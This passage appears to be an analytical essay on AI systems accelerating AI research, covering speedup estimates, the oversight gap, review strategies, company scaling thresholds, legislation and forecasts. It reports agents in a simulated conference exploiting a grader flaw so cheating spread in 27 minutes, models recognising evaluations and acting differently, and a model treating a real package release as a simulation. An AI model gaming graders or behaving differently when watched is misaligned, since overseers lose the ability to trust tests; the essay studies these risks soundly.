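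The last step adds little, because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found the results of little use for judging the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. People may also count work they would never have bothered to do without AI.

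The third step affects the result most. The calculation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from April 2026, gives labour slightly more weight than compute, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. Researchers would then have to be about 5.3 times faster to double the pace of progress. The post describes labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The table applies these exponents to METR's range, on the assumption that better methods previously supplied two thirds of progress, and leaves out the fourth step.

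| Exponent on labour | Overall pace 1.3× | Overall pace 2× | Overall pace 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7× | 3.7× | 7.2× |
| 0.55 | 2.0× | 5.3× | 12× |
| 0.5 | 2.1× | 6.3× | 16× |
| 0.3 | 3.5× | 21× | 102× |

So if the pace of progress has doubled, it is reasonable to infer that researchers are ten times as fast, but METR's wider range also allows for researchers who are only twice as fast. Other estimates from 2026 are lower. In April, Redwood Research's best guess was a speedup of 1.55 times, which would make overall progress about 18% faster by its formula. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that the eightfold rise in merged code implied a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone. If Cotra is right, either the speedup grew very quickly during the year or the earlier estimates were much too low.

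Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to a researcher who thinks, reads and types ten times faster, and experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Nobody reads ten times faster, though. If AI produces a tenfold gain by taking over parts of the work, Amdahl's law implies that people can still be doing at most a tenth of the original work at their old speed. On a project that used to take ten hours, they would have one hour to choose the problem, steer the agents and check the result. Cotra's figure, if correct, therefore suggests that AI systems already do a good part of the directing and checking, or that people do less of it for each result.

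### If compute is the limit

In a Cobb–Douglas function, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. If labour and compute have equal weights and the number of chips stays fixed, researchers who worked 100 times faster would make discoveries ten times faster. This may overstate the gain, because an idea that takes a minute to code can still need a week of training to test.

Economists have a more general formula, known as constant elasticity of substitution, that lets them set how easily one input can replace another. Under one fairly strict setting, it becomes Amdahl's law, with experiment compute as the part that doesn't get faster. If labour has weight *a* and researchers work *L* times faster, discoveries speed up by:

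1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*L*)

With equal weights, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of discovery. But in Cotra's second step, if overall progress has doubled, methods must be arriving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, so on this model AI labour alone could not have produced what METR observed. With a weight of 0.7 on labour, the limit rises to 3.3 times, and researchers would need to be seven times as fast to reach 2.5 times.

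METR's finding is therefore indirect evidence about the limit. If AI labour did double the pace, compute must be a weaker constraint than the equal-weight version implies. But the finding is inconclusive, because its range includes much smaller accelerations, and a faster increase in compute for experiments could also have contributed. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

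AI can also ease the limit by using compute more efficiently. On TasteVal, the best model matched the experts' result with less than half the compute. An agent that finds a bug before a training run saves all the compute the run would have used. These gains are hard to classify as either labour or compute, which is one reason economists' models give different results.

Chan and colleagues say compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work, among other things, could limit acceleration, though they think at least some speedup is plausible. Redwood Research prefers the Cobb–Douglas form for increases of up to about 30-fold, but says compute might become more of a constraint beyond that.

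What people will lack time to do depends partly on whether compute or labour limits AI research. If compute is the limit, a company can't run many more large experiments, however fast its agents write code. People could still examine each major result, and their most important job would be choosing the right experiments. If labour has been the limit, faster agents will produce far more results to check, and reviewers will fall behind sooner.

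### The oversight gap

A company needs to know whether its reviewers are falling behind, and it can't tell from their hours alone. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. In their definition, people provide oversight when they understand the research process and use that understanding to control it. An engineer who approves a change without understanding it has therefore provided little oversight, even though the record shows an approval.

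They also distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, meaning the expertise, time and tools it could use. A company may have enough capable reviewers but assign them to other work. Automation could give researchers more time for checking, but they might spend that time building more capable models, which would need more oversight.

The need for oversight can change even if the number of experiments does not. More capable systems might make fewer mistakes. But if progress speeds up, a decision to train the next model could produce a much larger jump in capability than it does today, so a mistake in that decision would matter more.

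Chan and colleagues propose metrics for tracking this. Five are most directly relevant to whether the gap is widening, though each can mislead a company that looks at it alone.

| What the company measures | A sign that the gap is widening | How the measure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less checking for each result | Better tools may let people check more in an hour |
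| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI settles more of them without human review | Some of the use may be harmless advice |
| What agents have permission to do | More permissions with no more monitoring | Agents may rarely use them |
| Defects that got past review | More serious defects, or longer delays in finding them | It counts only the defects that someone found |
| Attempts by AI to subvert the research | More attempts, or more that people find by luck | Better detection also raises the count |

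Companies can most easily start with time, high-stakes decisions and permissions. Studying past defects gives the most direct evidence but takes the most effort, because someone has to establish when each defect entered, who or what reviewed it, and why the review failed. Chan and colleagues would be particularly worried if defects rose while AI took part in more high-stakes decisions.

Chan and colleagues also suggest directing an AI system to sabotage an experiment and seeing whether the company's usual oversight catches it. The company could then check its oversight without waiting for real defects to appear. The test resembles planting errors for reviewers to find, but it covers the monitoring tools as well as the people.

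Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output, though the person need not understand that output. OpenAI publishes similar figures, including how often people intervene. Neither company has said what value would make it slow down, and Bodkin and colleagues object that the metrics don't show when to stop.

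That objection is fair, but a threshold for a poorly understood metric could also do harm. If a company promised to pause when people reviewed fewer than half of all changes, its engineers could meet the target by approving changes quickly, which would hide the gap the metric was supposed to reveal.

### Cheating that spread in 27 minutes

How quickly people notice a problem can matter as much as whether they notice it. A Google DeepMind simulation of a mathematics conference shows how little time they may have. The primary source is a case study of cheating and whistleblowing among research agents by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), and *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the events.

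The researchers asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library of accepted solutions. The researchers told them not to cheat and said the system would detect it, but only the automatic grader enforced the rule.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents properly solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent got stuck and found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off unproved statements as proved. The system automatically added accepted solutions to the library, so other agents could study the trick and copy it. Within 27 minutes, no unsolved problems were left, and about 14% of the agents had cheated.

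About a quarter of the agents objected, by auditing other agents' solutions, refusing to take part or filing complaints. Their objections could have warned a human supervisor early, but only if someone was reading them at the time. A supervisor who looked once an hour would have had a 45% chance of looking during those 27 minutes, and the cheating might already have been well advanced by then.

The researchers were studying how agents collaborate and hadn't planned to test for cheating, so this one episode can't show how often cheating will spread or how often other agents will object. But it suggests a simple precaution. When several agents complain about the same solution, the system could stop adding solutions to the library until a person has checked it. Some complaints would be mistaken and delay good work, so the team would have to decide how many should trigger a pause.

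### Ways to use limited attention

When a team has more work than it can check, it can check a random sample, review the riskiest parts, use AI reviewers or slow down. Suppose its agents produce 1,000 changes a week, of which 20 contain a serious fault. People have 100 hours to review them, and a careful review takes half an hour, so they can review 200 changes. They find 80% of the faults in the changes they review.

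Suppose also that the team can pick out 200 risky changes that contain 12 of the 20 faults, spread evenly. An AI reviewer reads every change, flags a third of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the changes without faults. People spend half an hour on each flagged change and recognise the real faults, then spend their remaining time on risky changes the AI did not flag.

| Approach | Faults found per 1,000 changes | Faults missed |
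|---|---|---|
| Review 200 changes at random | 3 | 17 |
| Review the 200 riskiest | 10 | 10 |
| Check the AI reviewer's flags, then the riskiest changes left | 12 | 8 |
| Produce only 200 changes a week and review them all | 16 | 4 |

Reviewing the riskiest changes works much better here than sampling at random, but only because the team can tell which changes are risky. A change to the code that scores a model is obviously risky, while a small edit to a data file may look harmless and still affect every later experiment. If the team never reviews the changes it considers safe, it won't find out when it has misjudged the risk.

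A small random sample can correct this. In the example, the 800 changes outside the risky group contain eight faults. If people reviewed 40 of these changes each week, they would find no faults in most weeks, but they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one over three months. They could then work out why their rule had missed it.

The AI reviewer adds surprisingly little because checking its flags takes 28 of the 100 hours. If it wrongly flagged 20% of sound changes instead of 5%, checking the flags would take all the available time. The team would then find about seven faults, fewer than if it ignored the AI reviewer and read the riskiest changes itself.

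Sampling can also test people's understanding. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick an important piece of research and question the people responsible for it, as in an oral examination for a doctorate. The researchers may not use AI to answer. They must thoroughly understand the design and the behaviour of the code, and be familiar with the main findings. They need not explain the inner workings of a model better than the rest of the field can. If they fail, work on that piece of research stops until they have fixed the problem.

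A modest number of audits could expose a widespread problem. If people don't understand 10% of a company's contributions, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of including at least one of those contributions. Earlier experiments on accountability suggest that the prospect of an audit might also make researchers check more carefully. But a researcher can understand a method and still believe a false result, so audits can't replace replication or tests. Audits also take time from the people who are already busiest.

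Slowing down lets the fewest faults through in the example, but the same 1,000 changes take five weeks instead of one. A company could limit the delay by slowing only the work that feeds into its next model, or by letting agents explore freely and limiting how many results it adopts. Bodkin and colleagues describe broader proposals, such as capping the compute for capabilities research or making companies wait before they use a new model for AI research.

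Competition makes these proposals hard for one company to adopt alone. On 12 September 2026, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

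## Deciding whether to train and release the successor

A reviewer checks whether a result is true, and an approver then decides whether the company should build, use or sell a model based on it. Even if a new training method passes every check, there may be reason to wait, for instance if it would produce a model the company couldn't yet monitor or protect from theft. The approver also has to act on incomplete evidence, because reviewers rarely answer every question in time.

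### Four decisions

People often talk about approving a model as if it happened once. A company makes at least four such decisions, usually in this order:

1. Start a large training run. There is no model to test yet, so the approver relies on forecasts from smaller runs and earlier models. Security and monitoring have to be ready for the most capable model the run could plausibly produce, which may be well above the forecast.
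2. Use the model inside the company. Staff can now test it. The approver needs to know how it behaves when it can read private code and run programs, and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.
3. Let it work on its own successor. The model will now affect the next one's data, tests and training code. The approver needs evidence that it doesn't sabotage research, and that the company would catch it if it did.
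4. Release it. Strangers will try to misuse the model, so the approver needs to know what it could help them do, how hard its safeguards are to get around, and how quickly the company could withdraw it.

A company that uses a model internally can end up letting it work on its successor without anyone deciding to. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, a model that helps engineers with their ordinary work may already be writing parts of the system that will train the next model. Someone has to set an explicit limit, for example by keeping the model away from the tests that will be used to evaluate its successor.

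Each approval can also make the next one harder to refuse. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has paid to train it and its own staff depend on it.

### Why internal use matters most

A model can affect the next generation months before its own release, though release gets most of the public attention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes how models in wide use inside an AI company could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

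An AI system's influence on its successor is hard to undo. A company can shut a model down in minutes, but the code, data and test results the model produced remain, and its successor may already have learned from them.

People inside the company may also notice problems late. US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about incidents in which its models had misbehaved during evaluations. According to his letter, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

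Outsiders usually learn even later. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. Just before a new report comes out, the latest public one can therefore describe the company as it was seven months earlier. If models are improving at twice the old pace, that equals 14 months of progress at the old pace.

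Anthropic narrows this gap by promising a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. But the model can be in use during those 30 days. Outside checks on internal use are at least possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

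A pause on releases does not by itself restrict internal use. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company could still use such models in its own research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training, which is an earlier stage of the process.

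### What the companies' frameworks require

The leading companies publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one calls for. Anthropic's current version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

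- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- That progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
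- If the trend continued, it would have to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which is together equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years give an 81-fold increase, so a company that achieved this in one year would have doubled its pace. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity.

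The table compares this threshold with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company can revise its own framework at any time.

| Threshold | What meets it | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research staff, or has helped to double the pace of progress | Carries out planned work on security, monitoring and testing, and reports on it with outside review |
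| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Meets a stricter security standard |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI surpasses human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tightens security and reviews the case for safety, including before large-scale internal use |
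| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Holds the same review, with stricter security |

A company whose models were improving at twice the old pace would meet Anthropic's threshold if the other conditions held. It would probably meet Google DeepMind's threshold for acceleration, which doesn't specify a number, but would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. OpenAI's framework requires the firmest response, but might not require it until research was moving extremely fast.

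According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

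### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

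METR reviewed the part of the report about automated research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It disagreed with Anthropic over whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which METR thought plausible. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

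Such estimates are far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. But the public was told "less than two", which suggests there is more time left than "almost exactly two" would.

On 2 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra argued, based on METR's public assessment, that Anthropic had already met it. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that it did not think its new Claude Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

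As Zinner points out, Anthropic's last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. Much of the wider dispute comes from how a doubling is defined. METR's baseline may have included an unusually slow stretch, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress, so a doubling by METR's measure might not be one by Anthropic's. But Anthropic can also count progress that it expects and hasn't yet seen.

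Counting expected progress makes sense, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much faster it expects progress to be.

The company had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covered. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, because then progress might not keep accelerating. This exclusion is reasonable given the threshold's purpose. Still, the company was changing a threshold it was about to reach, and outsiders had no say in the change.

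The policy does not require Anthropic to stop training when it crosses the threshold. Anthropic must get a full outside review if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but it says Mythos 5.2 does not. It's therefore unclear whether the November determination triggers the review, and Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

### Why the evidence is getting weaker

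A test is most useful to an approver when the model fails it. If a model can't do a week of research unaided, the company has a strong argument that it won't take over the research programme. Once the model passes nearly every task, the test shows only the minimum it can do.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the relevant abilities as increasingly hard to measure.

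Evaluators have had to turn to information that only the company holds. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This may well be better evidence than another saturated test, but the evaluator has less evidence of its own to compare it with.

Staff surveys have a similar weakness. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used one to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the survey summary counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the argument overlooked that research could accelerate greatly before full automation. METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. An approver who relied only on the report would have reached the right conclusion for inadequate reasons.

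Redactions limit who can find such mistakes. If the redacted details would help other companies go faster, as Anthropic argues, publishing everything would speed up the race that the thresholds are meant to slow. It would be better to let more independent people read the unredacted reports. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who may raise concerns, but they work for the company they would be criticising.

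### Models that suspect a test

An approver also needs to know whether a model behaves as well in ordinary use as it does in tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of realistic tasks, but never when it suspects a test. If evaluators could run 1,000 tasks without making it suspicious, they would almost certainly see some misbehaviour. If it suspects a test in 960 of them, only 40 tasks are informative, and the evaluators have a 67% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

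This example is deliberately pessimistic. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may not behave differently. But the effect can be large. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts once it learned that a task was a benchmark. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its case for safety.

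Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In one incident in Casar's letter, Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment was real, but according to the Office of Rep. Casar, it "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A model that has met thousands of artificial emergencies may come to assume that its actions have no consequences. More realistic tests would help with the first problem, but they wouldn't stop a suspicious model from treating a real system as another test.

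Records of ordinary work are better evidence than test results because the model has less reason to suspect a test. But no such records exist when a company first decides whether to use a model internally. The company can give a small group access to the model, limit the model's permissions, and review what it does before deciding whether to use it more widely. That takes weeks, during which competitors may be using their own models freely.

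### What makes approval more than a signature

A named person should be responsible for the decision, so that responsibility isn't spread across a group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, whom Brinsa identifies as Sam McCandlish, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. Both co-founded Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic bars outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, but doesn't apply this rule to the two people who approve the decision.

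The approver must also be able to refuse. A refusal means little if others in the company can overrule it without having to explain themselves publicly. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, normally receive a risk report after the two executives have approved it. They must give explicit approval only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

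Time to review the evidence is easier to arrange, but also easier to lose. The August risk report is 186 pages long, so at two minutes a page an approver would need more than six hours to read it once. Checking a doubtful claim could take days. A company could set a minimum period between the last important piece of evidence and the decision. It could also have the approver write down beforehand which findings would lead to a refusal, since it's easy to explain away a bad result once a launch date is set.

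Outside auditors can catch what the company misses or would rather not dwell on, but their usefulness depends on the terms they work under. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lightweight review based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

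The full review in Anthropic's policy is stronger. Reviewers see almost everything, have 30 days to comment, and may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does, normally after the executives have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to finish such reviews before the board considers the report. Until it does, outside reviewers can embarrass the company but can do little to prevent a decision. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time.

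### What governments could require

In the United States, companies still make these decisions themselves. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist. The deadlines carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, and don't give auditors the power to stop a model.

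Congress could create that power. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when the government would step in:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
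- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, despite the power to block a model.

If approval came at release, the company would already have trained the model and perhaps used it to build the next one. Evaluators inside the company could see those earlier decisions, so the SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to automated research. But 18 months is a long time if progress has already doubled in speed.

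In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation of this broader kind. He proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a general effort to pace development, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. But a speed limit would require agreement on how to measure speed, and the dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows that this is hard even for a single company.

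### Conditions for a verified slowdown

Anthropic argued in June that the world should keep the option to slow or pause the development of leading models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Anthropic has committed to delays in only two situations, both of which apply once it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research.

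If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

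The main objection is that neither condition is likely to hold when a slowdown matters most. Companies feel the most pressure to hurry when a close competitor has weak or unknown safeguards, and such a competitor meets neither condition. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold, and if every company waits for proof that the others are being careful, none of them has to slow down.

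Anthropic answers that pausing alone would leave the least careful developers in front. That argument is stronger against a long pause than against a delay of a few weeks, which might reduce the lead only slightly and give people time to examine a model before it starts work on its successor. Anthropic also says it may pause in situations its commitments don't cover, and its decisions in November show that it is willing to take some steps alone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development, so an agreement may be more likely than it was.

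Such an agreement would have to cover what companies do internally. Anyone can see whether a competitor has released a model, but not whether its agents are training the next one. Embedded evaluators could check this if every leading company admitted them, let them see its training runs and unreleased models, and allowed them to report its violations to the others.

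## Whether the human role will last or shrink

An agreement to slow down would give people more time to direct and check AI research, but whether they still do so in ten years depends on why they do it now. Defenders of the human role tend to treat three separate claims as one.

The ability claim is that people choose problems and judge results better than AI systems do. The trust claim is that people have to check AI systems, however capable, because nobody can yet confirm that these systems are reliable and pursue the right aims. The entitlement claim is that people should decide where the research goes, even if a machine would decide better, because they have to live with the results.

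| Claim | What would defeat it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Results that are just as good when no person chooses or judges | A capable model that misbehaves |
| Trust | An independent way to confirm how a model behaves when nobody can check its work | A model that does better research |
| Entitlement | A moral argument, for example that the delay costs too many lives | A model that does better research, or one that people can trust |

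A company that wants good results will keep people involved as long as they do some of the work better than AI systems. The desire for good results doesn't automatically protect a role people hold because they are trusted more or are entitled to it, so they could lose that role while the arguments for it were still sound.

### Whether models will acquire taste

Favaro and Clark suggest in the Anthropic essay on AI that builds itself that research taste may be a skill that models lack at first and later acquire. They compare it to explaining why a joke is funny, working out what someone else believes and solving linguistic riddles, all of which models once did badly.

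The comparison is imperfect because feedback on research agendas is much slower. People can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke is right, so developers can see whether a model is improving, but nobody learns for years whether a research agenda was wise. Models have gained ground where feedback is quick, as in Anthropic's test of next steps, but the best model was still well short of the experts on the proposals that TASTE used, where feedback is slow or missing.

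AI systems may also acquire some parts of research taste before others. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents proposed directions very close to those the human authors had taken in their own papers. Their main problem came later, when they had to judge whether their evidence answered the question. The human authors scored the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are thin evidence, but they suggest that a model could match people at proposing research well before it matches them at knowing when the research is finished.

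### How much incremental progress proves

Favaro and Clark also argue that most progress is incremental, since ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart.

This argument is a good reply to the view that automation has to wait for an AI genius. It is weaker as an argument that people will lose their role, because someone still has to choose which increments to pursue. Favaro and Clark themselves report that Anthropic's staff now have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

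Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, made a broader objection in a September 2026 note. He sets aside the agents' poor results, because better models may soon improve on them, and argues that automating tasks, automating a process and speeding up progress are three different things. He thinks AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise.

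Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, and they still need engineers. These teams ship software moderately faster, but it's unclear how much better off their users are. Narayanan also points out that science as a whole has slowed by most measures, even as individual researchers have become more productive. AI could worsen this slowdown if researchers all use similar models and their ideas converge.

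The software precedent is persuasive about the next year or two but less so about the long run, because companies can redesign a process to need less human work. The company in He and colleagues' study did this when it moved much of its code review to machines.

### Competition and slow human steps

Suppose each new generation of models takes four weeks of work by AI systems and two weeks of human review. A company that keeps the review produces fewer than nine generations a year, while a rival that drops it produces 13. If the rival's models are nearly as good, the careful company falls behind even though its reviewers do useful work.

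Conitzer uses game theory to ask when this kind of pressure leads to a bad outcome. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains a benefit of 1, and each process that anyone starts does expected damage *r* to both of them. One developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival starts | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer starts | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
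| Developer does not | −*r* | 0 |

In both columns, a developer's payoff is 1 − *r* higher if it starts than if it doesn't. So if *r* is below 1, each developer starts regardless of what it expects the other to do. When both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative if *r* is above one half. Between one half and 1, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers start even though both would be better off if neither did. If *r* is above 1, starting harms the developer itself, so a sensible developer would hold back even without an agreement.

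In these payoffs, two processes are twice as dangerous as one. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which either every process ends in disaster or none does, so a second one adds no risk. If *r* is 1.5, a developer whose rival has started loses 1.5 by not starting and only 0.5 by starting too. It is then stable for both developers to start and also for neither to start, but both prefer that neither starts. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable, each of whom lights candles only because the other does.

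Competition therefore doesn't make the loss of the human role inevitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, developers need an enforceable agreement, while in the flammable house they mainly need confidence that the other side will hold back. Claiming that "they will do it anyway" weakens that confidence, which makes it more likely that they will.

In the model, the decision is a single button, but companies can remove people one step at a time without ever deciding to remove them all. Conitzer notes that defining a red line could create a sharp decision. Narayanan thinks a closed loop would be easier and more important to regulate than the amount of computing power a company uses.

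### Forecasts of full automation

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The essay *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes his definition of this as an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark describes a person telling a system to make a better version of itself and the system doing so without help. Axios says Anthropic's warnings also support its image as the responsible AI company.

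Clark's figure is a personal judgment based on public information, and it is mainly about what AI systems could do. A company could own a system with that ability and still refuse to let it work unsupervised. Even in Clark's example, a person gives the instruction.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, projects an earlier date. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

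Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. If the remaining 74% halved every four months, it would be just under 5% by the end of 2027, which is close to full automation by this measure. But the percentage wouldn't show whether that last 5% consisted of formatting reports or deciding what to train. A person also still approves the work that Claude "leads", so Claude's share could reach 100% with people involved throughout. Narayanan observed in September that the next level on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%.

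Some forecasts are even shorter. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. It will compound only if each gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement, a condition that Good's original argument left out.

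Dismissing the forecasts because they sound extreme would still be unwise. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates.

### The precedent of chess teams

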